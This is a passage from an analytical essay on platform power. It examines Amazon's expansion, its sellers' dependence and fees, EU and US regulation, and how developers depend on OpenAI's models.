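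Amazon did much the same with computing. It needed data centers to run its website, recommend products and plan deliveries, and a large data center costs less per calculation than a small one. By renting out computing power, Amazon used its machines more fully and had a reason to build more. Orders also produced records of what people bought, where and when, which helped Amazon decide where to put the next warehouse and what to stock in it. Kenney and colleagues argue that these shared resources make Amazon different from a conglomerate, whose businesses may have little in common except an owner.

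But Prime reduced Amazon's earnings for years, and next-day delivery, introduced in 2019, raised costs sharply. Amazon could continue because investors long accepted losses and thin margins. Competitors had to match its shipping with fewer parcels to spread the cost over, and usually with less patient shareholders. So part of what looks like platform power is the power of cheap capital, which Peck and Phillips also stressed.

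Like the warehouses on cheap land, much of this chain does not need a platform. Sears had already gone from mail order into stores and insurance by the early 1930s. Amazon does need a platform for its outside sellers and the fees, huge selection and information about which products are selling that they add. This also creates a mismatch between the two halves of the study, because the case study treats Amazon's warehouses and cloud as major parts of a platform firm's expansion, while the coders left the cloud out and did not treat Amazon's own warehouses as part of its platform.

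Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has since grown much faster than the stores it grew out of. Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026) reports that AWS sales rose 39 percent to $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and that its operating income reached $17.8 billion. Amazon (2026) put operating income for the whole company at $28.1 billion, so AWS supplied more than 60 percent of it. James's *Amazon CEO says retail business is being slept on* (2026) reports that sales at Amazon's online stores, excluding those by outside sellers, rose 2 percent to $68.5 billion. Over the year to September, Amazon spent $42 billion more cash than it brought in, mostly because of investment in AI infrastructure.

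This supports the idea that one of Amazon's businesses can grow out of another. It is weaker evidence that the businesses keep strengthening one another, because an AI company that rents Amazon's computers does not bring shoppers to Amazon's website. The newest data centers result more from demand for AI than from anything in the chain that Kenney and colleagues describe.

### Where Amazon failed

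In 1999 Amazon opened an auction site and zShops, an online mall where merchants had their own storefronts. Both failed. eBay already had the buyers and sellers for auctions, and the online mall did not work for Yahoo either. Amazon then tried a simpler design, the Marketplace, which showed outside sellers' products beside its own in search results, so shoppers did not have to visit a separate part of the site. It succeeded and became central to the company.

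The Fire Phone, launched in 2014, sold poorly, and Amazon also gave up its attempt to copy its American business in China. These efforts probably failed for the same reason as Auctions, which was that other platforms had already attracted the participants Amazon needed. Developers were writing apps for Apple's and Google's phones, and Chinese merchants were selling through Alibaba. Amazon's data, warehouses and money did not overcome its rivals' ecosystems. This is good evidence that ecosystems matter as much as Kenney and Zysman believe, but it also means that a mega-platform cannot enter every industry it likes.

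Amazon had a different kind of trouble with physical stores. In 2020 it had 26 Go stores, where cameras and sensors recorded what shoppers picked up so they could leave without checking out. In January 2026 it announced that it would close the remaining 14 and all 58 of its Fresh supermarkets. Wahba (2026), in *Amazon is closing its futuristic Go and Fresh stores*, lists them with earlier failures, including bookstores, mall kiosks and a clothing chain called Style. He argues that Amazon was good at logistics and technology but poor at choosing and presenting merchandise. Amazon said it had not found "the right economic model needed for large-scale expansion".

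Whole Foods, which Amazon bought, has done better. It has more than 550 stores, and Amazon plans to open over 100 more in the next few years. Amazon is converting some of its failed supermarkets into Whole Foods stores, including a 30,000-square-foot store in Virginia (Woolsey, 2026, *Whole Foods replacing shuttered Amazon Fresh in Fairfax City*). Physical stores brought in $5.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, under 3 percent of Amazon's sales.

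Amazon's Go stores are closing, but more than 360 locations run by other companies, including hospitals and sports arenas, now use their checkout system. Like Amazon's computing, the system began as an internal tool and became something Amazon sells to others. Kenney and colleagues wrote that an unsuccessful initiative "can be abandoned with little loss". That is probably true of a website feature, and even of software written for a shop, but a supermarket also has a lease and a staff. Their account of cheap, constant experiments best fits the parts of Amazon that consist of software.

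### Amazon and other platforms

Kenney and colleagues call Amazon "both an anomalous and iconic case study" and say it is not typical of platform firms. They still think its expansion shows, in extreme form, what platform firms tend to do, and they offer Uber and Airbnb as smaller examples.

These examples are mixed. Uber's meal delivery took it into a different industry, but the study also lists its JUMP electric bicycles, which Uber had handed over to the scooter company Lime in 2020. Airbnb's additions, such as local tours and activities, mostly stayed within travel. The coding exercise is also evidence against a general tendency, because it found many narrower platforms, such as Zillow in real estate and Upwork in professional services, which Kenney and colleagues say "largely remain within traditional industrial verticals".

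eBay is perhaps the most useful comparison. In the late 1990s it was Amazon's main competitor and was very profitable, while Amazon was losing money. It had the buyers, the sellers and the data that came with them. Yet it never built a delivery network to match Amazon's, and it did not become a mega-platform. Owning a successful platform was therefore not enough to make a firm expand as Amazon did. Amazon's managers chose to spend heavily on warehouses and computers, and its shareholders let them. Kenney and Zysman have always said that corporate strategy helps decide what platforms become, and eBay bears them out on this better than it supports the idea that platforms naturally spread from industry to industry.

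A fairer test would start with every sizable platform in a given year, such as 2005, and count how many had entered a new industry ten or twenty years later and how many of those ventures had lasted. The list would include Amazon, eBay and many firms that few people remember.

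## Power over those who depend on a platform: Amazon's sellers and AI developers

The 2021 study relies on an article by Kenney and Donato Cutolo of the University of Bologna to show how much a platform's owner can demand of the businesses that use it, because a count of industries cannot measure this. Cutolo and Kenney (2021), in *Platform-Dependent Entrepreneurs*, define such entrepreneurs as people whose businesses cannot operate without a platform they do not control, including Amazon sellers, app developers and YouTubers. They trace the owner's power over these people to the platform's code and to the contract that everyone must accept before using the platform.

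### Code and contract

A platform's code permits some actions and blocks others. For years Uber's app had no way to tip a driver, because Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, thought tipping created "friction". According to Marinova (2017), Uber introduced tipping in Houston, Minneapolis and Seattle in late June 2017 and across the United States by July 18. Kenney and colleagues incorrectly date the change to 2018.

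Cutolo and Kenney give two more examples from Uber. A driver whose passenger failed to appear could leave after five minutes and collect a cancellation fee, but before 2016 the app had no timer, and a driver who misjudged the time might lose the fee. In 2016 Uber also began quoting fares in advance. Before that change, a passenger could wait in the car and compare the fare with what the driver received. Uber then delayed showing drivers their pay, which prevented this comparison without a rule forbidding it.

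The contract matters just as much, and its key clause lets the platform's owner change the terms unilaterally, often with little or no notice. The terms can also steer people without forbidding anything. Amazon pays self-published e-book authors 70 percent of the price if they charge between $2.99 and $9.99, and 35 percent otherwise. An author who raises the price from $9.99 to $10.99 earns $3.85 a copy instead of $6.99, and would have to charge about $20 to earn as much per copy as before.

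Businesses depended on powerful customers and landlords long before platforms existed, but Cutolo and Kenney argue that those businesses have more protection than ones that depend on a platform. A manufacturer can usually choose among Walmart, Costco and Target, and signs a contract that protects both sides for a fixed period. They also argue that a landlord cannot end a lease because the tenant's shop is doing well. The distinction is fair, although the landlord can raise the rent when the lease runs out. The shopkeeper's main advantages over a platform-dependent business are time to prepare and, usually, other buildings to rent.

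### Who needs whom

Cutolo and Kenney take their theory of power from the sociologist Richard Emerson, who argued in 1962 that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. B's dependence increases with how much B wants something A controls, and decreases the more easily B can get it elsewhere. Power is therefore a feature of a relationship, so Amazon has a great deal of it over a candle maker who gets nine-tenths of her orders there, and much less over one who gets a tenth.

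Amazon depends on its sellers too, since they make more than half of its merchandise sales. But it has about 2 million active sellers, and losing one would hardly affect it. Cutolo and Kenney therefore object to colleagues who call the two sides partners or write that they "share a common fate". For the same reason, Kenney, Zysman and Bearson compared platforms to a switchboard rather than to the network that the engineer Paul Baran imagined in the early 1960s, in which a message could take many routes and no single point controlled the traffic.

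### Selling candles on Amazon

The candle maker mainly wants customers. *The Platform Economy Matures* cites an estimate that 47 percent of American shopping searches began on Amazon in 2018 and 35 percent on Google. Amazon handled about 38 percent of US online retail sales in 2019, and most later estimates are close to 40 percent. But online sales are only about a sixth of all retail sales, so Amazon's share of the total is nearer 6 percent. A candle maker who can supply several good local shops depends on Amazon much less than one who sells only online.

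Amazon prevents sellers from contacting their customers directly by routing messages through anonymous e-mail addresses. If it suspends sellers' accounts, they cannot write to tell customers where to find them. Even if they win an appeal, competitors will have overtaken them in the rankings. Sellers can also lose their listings for reasons unrelated to their conduct. In 2018 Apple agreed to sell on Amazon, and in return Amazon removed the listings of independent resellers that Apple had not authorized.

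Her sales also depend on where her candles appear in the search results. Suppose she makes $5 on a candle before advertising. She would pay almost $5 for an advertisement that wins a sale she would otherwise lose, and so would a competitor with similar candles. Cutolo and Kenney conclude that sellers will bid for advertisements until they are left with the lowest profit they can accept. The argument works best for interchangeable products, because a seller whose customers search for her by name can keep more of the $5.

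The research firm Marketplace Pulse estimated in 2023 that a typical seller paid Amazon about 15 percent of the sale price in commission, 20 to 35 percent for storage and delivery, and up to 15 percent for advertising, which together could exceed half the price. Zysman and Kenney's word "tax" fits only some of these fees, since a seller would have to pay somebody to store and deliver her goods anyway. But using Amazon's warehouses makes it easier to offer goods through Prime, so a seller who delivers her own orders may lose customers.

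Until 2019 Amazon's contracts also contained a price-parity clause, which forbade sellers to charge less elsewhere. Suppose Amazon's fees on a $25 candle come to $8, leaving the seller $17. If she can ship a candle herself for $3, she could sell it on her own website for $22 and keep $19, which would be better for both her and the customer. The clause ruled this out, and it protected Amazon's fees because shoppers could not avoid them by going to a cheaper site. Kenney and his co-authors write that Amazon still pressed sellers not to undercut it after the clause ended.

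### When Amazon competes with its sellers

Amazon can see what its sellers sell, at what price and in which colors. A former employee told Capitol Forum, a news service, that if Amazon wanted to enter the market for folders, he would look up every folder on the site, find the most popular colors and prices, and then "we'd go off and make it ourselves". Another said that Amazon's most valuable information was who had searched for a product in the past, and that Amazon did not share this with sellers.

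In *Competing with Complementors* (2018), Feng Zhu and Qihong Liu studied which of its outside sellers' products Amazon chooses to sell itself. They collected data on about 164,000 products in 22 subcategories that outside sellers, but not Amazon, were offering in June 2013. Ten months later, Amazon had begun selling about 3 percent of them. It was more likely to start selling products that were popular and had good ratings, which suggests it was seeking successful products rather than trying to replace bad sellers. Customers then paid less for shipping, but the affected sellers became less inclined to expand on Amazon.

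Cutolo and Kenney summarize Zhu and Liu's study as showing that Amazon targeted sellers with high profit margins. Zhu and Liu could see prices, ratings and sales ranks, but not what sellers had paid for their stock, so it is safer to say that Amazon targeted popular products. They also studied Amazon selling the same products as its sellers, which is different from copying a product such as a folder. Amazon began selling 3 percent of the products in ten months, which is a small share, although it matters more if Amazon picks the products that sellers depend on for their income.

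Store brands are common in retail, as Kenney and his co-authors acknowledge. A supermarket also knows which cereal sells best and can put its own version at eye level. Estimates of Amazon's private-label sales in 2019 ranged from $1 billion to $2.5 billion, under 1 percent of the company's revenue, although Amazon was strong in a few products, such as batteries. The better objection to Amazon's brands is that the company competes with sellers who have no comparable marketplace to move to. A supermarket usually buys the cereal before selling it and so bears the loss if nobody wants it, whereas on Amazon the outside seller often bears the cost of finding out whether a product will sell.

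### Can sellers leave?

Platforms also make it much easier to start a business, as Cutolo and Kenney say. The candle maker can list her first candle at almost no cost, keep her job while she finds out whether her candles sell, and use Amazon's payment system and warehouses as orders grow. Someone opening a shop has to pay rent before the first customer arrives. Many sellers probably had no realistic way to start a business without depending on Amazon.

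Cutolo and Kenney think a shopkeeper's risks tend to fall as she gains regular customers and a reputation of her own, while a successful Amazon seller has more and more to lose by leaving, because her reviews and ranking stay on Amazon. They illustrate this with a diagram, not with data on how businesses fared. A useful test would follow sellers and shopkeepers who started in the same year and compare how many survived and what they earned.

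A seller can depend less on Amazon by listing the same goods on eBay or Etsy, which takes little extra work, by opening her own website, or by using Amazon to find customers and then trying to bring them to that site. According to the 2021 study, sellers nevertheless have no close substitute for Amazon. Both points can be true, because a seller who can easily list a candle elsewhere will find it hard to reach as many buyers there. Even with her own website, she may need to advertise on Google or Facebook.

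Nike, with a famous name and a busy website of its own, had as good a chance as any seller of doing without Amazon. It joined in 2017, after Amazon agreed to act against counterfeits and unlicensed sellers, and left in 2019 because it felt that Amazon had not kept the agreement. It returned in 2025. The return partly reflected Nike's wider retreat from selling directly to customers, but it suggests that even a very strong brand can find it costly to stay off Amazon.

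Small sellers have sometimes done better by acting together. In November 2018 AbeBooks, a site for used and rare books that Amazon owns, banned sellers in several countries over payment arrangements. Hundreds of booksellers elsewhere withdrew their listings in protest, and AbeBooks gave way. The booksellers had other places to sell and a strong sense of belonging to the same trade. The YouTubers who organized with the German union IG Metall in 2019 had fewer alternatives, and Google agreed to discuss some issues but refused to negotiate pay. American sellers who bargained together over fees might break antitrust law, which could treat them as a cartel.

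The argument that sellers depend on the platform is therefore strong for those who sell only online and have no well-known brand, but it weakens quickly for those with customers elsewhere. Neither Cutolo and Kenney nor the 2021 study reports how many sellers are in each position, which is the figure we would most like to have.

### Gatekeepers under European law

Zysman and Kenney call any platform a gatekeeper if its owner decides whether and on what terms sellers and customers can meet. Yelp can be a gatekeeper for a restaurant. The EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022 uses the term for a short list of very large firms. Such a firm must have a significant impact on the EU market, run an important gateway between businesses and their customers, and hold a position that is entrenched or soon will be.

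The Act presumes that a firm passes if it meets these thresholds:

| Requirement | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Size | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year |
| Presence | The same core service in at least three EU countries |
| Users | At least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU |
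| Durability | The user numbers met in each of the last three years |

A firm can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a smaller firm after an investigation. The services it designated in September 2023 included Amazon's marketplace.

Several of the Act's duties address the candle maker's problems. Amazon may not stop her from charging less elsewhere or from making offers to customers she found through its marketplace. It may not rank its own products more favorably than hers or use her private sales data to compete with her. It must also give her access to the data her sales generate. The Commission can fine a firm up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, or up to 20 percent for repeated violations.

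In April 2025 the Commission issued its first fines under the Act, €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta. Apple was fined for restricting app developers from telling customers about cheaper offers outside its App Store, a practice close to what Cutolo and Kenney describe. But the right to send customers elsewhere helps developers only if customers are willing to go. No competitor gained when the Act ended Google's shortcut to its own maps, so the alternatives that would reduce dependence in Emerson's theory may be slow to appear.

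Kenney and his co-authors warned that regulators who concentrate on the giants would overlook platforms that dominate a single industry. The Act only partly addresses this concern. The Commission's designation of Booking.com in May 2024 helps hotels, but Yelp and Etsy are far too small to meet the Act's thresholds. A less demanding EU regulation from 2019 also covers platforms well below those thresholds. It requires platforms to give businesses 15 days' notice of changes to their terms and to explain the main factors in their rankings. These rules are probably more useful than the Act to a restaurant or craft seller that depends on a middle-sized platform, but the Commission proposed repealing them in November 2025.

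After pressure from small retailers, India took the more drastic step of making Amazon and Walmart's Flipkart choose between running a marketplace and selling their own goods on it. Cutolo and Kenney are wary of breaking platforms up, because so many people earn a living on them. They prefer advance notice of higher fees, fair appeals for suspended sellers and perhaps councils where sellers and buyers can discuss changes.

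### The American case against Amazon

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon in September 2023, joined by 17 state attorneys general. Shepardson reported for Reuters that the FTC accuses Amazon of running an illegal monopoly, in part by fighting sellers' efforts to offer lower prices on other sites. Amazon answered that the FTC had confused normal retail practices with anticompetitive ones, according to RTTNews.

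Judge John Chun let the case go ahead in 2024 but dismissed a few of the states' claims, Fortune (2024) reported. In a dispute over evidence in February 2026, the FTC said that Amazon executives had used disappearing messages to hide the purpose of rules that created an artificial price floor across online stores. Amazon called the accusation "reckless", according to Law360.

The trial was first due in October 2026, but an order moved it to March 29, 2027 (MLex, *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027*, 2025). A judge will decide the case without a jury. As of December 2026, no court has ruled on whether Amazon's treatment of its sellers' prices was an illegal use of monopoly power.

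The price floor works as it does in the candle example, and it may also raise prices for shoppers who never use Amazon. But even a complete victory for the FTC would not resolve much of Cutolo and Kenney's complaint, because American antitrust law does not generally prevent a firm from changing its terms at short notice or suspending a seller without a good explanation.

### Developers who depend on OpenAI

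In *Generative AI platforms as institutional catalysts of digital entrepreneurship*, Nzembayie and Urbano applied Cutolo and Kenney's idea to businesses built on AI models. They followed OpenAI and the firms that relied on it from June 2020 to August 2025. They coded 100 of OpenAI's announcements, analyzed reactions on a developer forum and the site Hacker News to 32 events, and collected evidence on 24 ventures.

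Zysman and Kenney argue that AI developers depend on OpenAI for a capability, whereas Amazon's sellers depend on Amazon for customers. Amazon can hide a seller's candle in its search results without changing the candle itself. When OpenAI changes a model, an AI legal assistant built on it may start to write differently, even if its developer has changed nothing.

| | Seller on Amazon | Developer using OpenAI's models |
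|---|---|---|
| Main thing needed | Customers | A working model |
| Who knows the customer | Mostly Amazon | Usually the developer |
| Power through code | Search ranking | Changes to models, limits on use |
| Power through contract | Fees and selling rules | Prices and acceptable-use rules |
| Competition from the owner | Amazon's own goods | ChatGPT and its new features |
| Way to depend less | Other sites, own shop | Other models, software that can switch between them |

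Dependence also varied with how a firm used the models. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, built its core product on them. Notion added AI features to note-taking software that people already used, so it could have lost access to the models and still had a product to sell.

Nzembayie and Urbano scored the online reactions from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive). The average was +0.8 in 2020 and 2021, when developers were delighted to get access to GPT-3, and −0.3 during what the study calls the crisis of 2025. Anger peaked in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and withdrew older models without warning. The company soon restored access, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that "we totally screwed up".

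This episode is weaker evidence about developers than it looks, because OpenAI removed the older models from the menu in ChatGPT but still let developers use models such as GPT-4o through its programming interface. A better example from the study is the Assistants API, a set of tools for building AI assistants. OpenAI announced that it would retire these tools, which forced firms to rebuild parts of their products, but it gave them about a year's notice, far more than the 15 days that the EU required of platforms in 2019.

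The sentiment scores also come from people who chose to post online, and the 24 ventures were firms that had publicly credited OpenAI's models. The study could easily have missed firms that failed quietly or switched to a competitor without trouble. It shows that users grew angrier, but not that OpenAI's decisions cost dependent firms money or put them out of business.

Nzembayie and Urbano limit their theory to cases where a developer cannot readily replace the model. That condition is harder to meet in December 2026, because several companies offer strong models and open-weight models are only months behind. A developer can put a layer of software between the product and the model, so that requests can go to OpenAI one day and Anthropic the next. The developer still has to test whether the product works as well with the new model, and a legal tool needs more testing than a program that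 suggests birthday messages. But a firm that can switch in a few weeks is much less dependent than a candle maker who would lose most of her buyers by leaving Amazon.

"Platform" may not be the best word for what AI companies control. The preprint *From the Platform Society to the AI Society* argues that the emerging AI society makes sense only in relation to the platform society it came from. This is convincing about the money and computing power behind AI, much of which came from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. But thinking of OpenAI as a platform draws attention to how it treats the developers who build on its models, while some of its most important decisions come earlier, when its staff choose what a model learns from and how it should answer. These choices affect someone who asks ChatGPT about an illness even if no outside developer is involved. Cutolo and Kenney's theory was not designed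 to explain that person's position, though it explains the developer's well.
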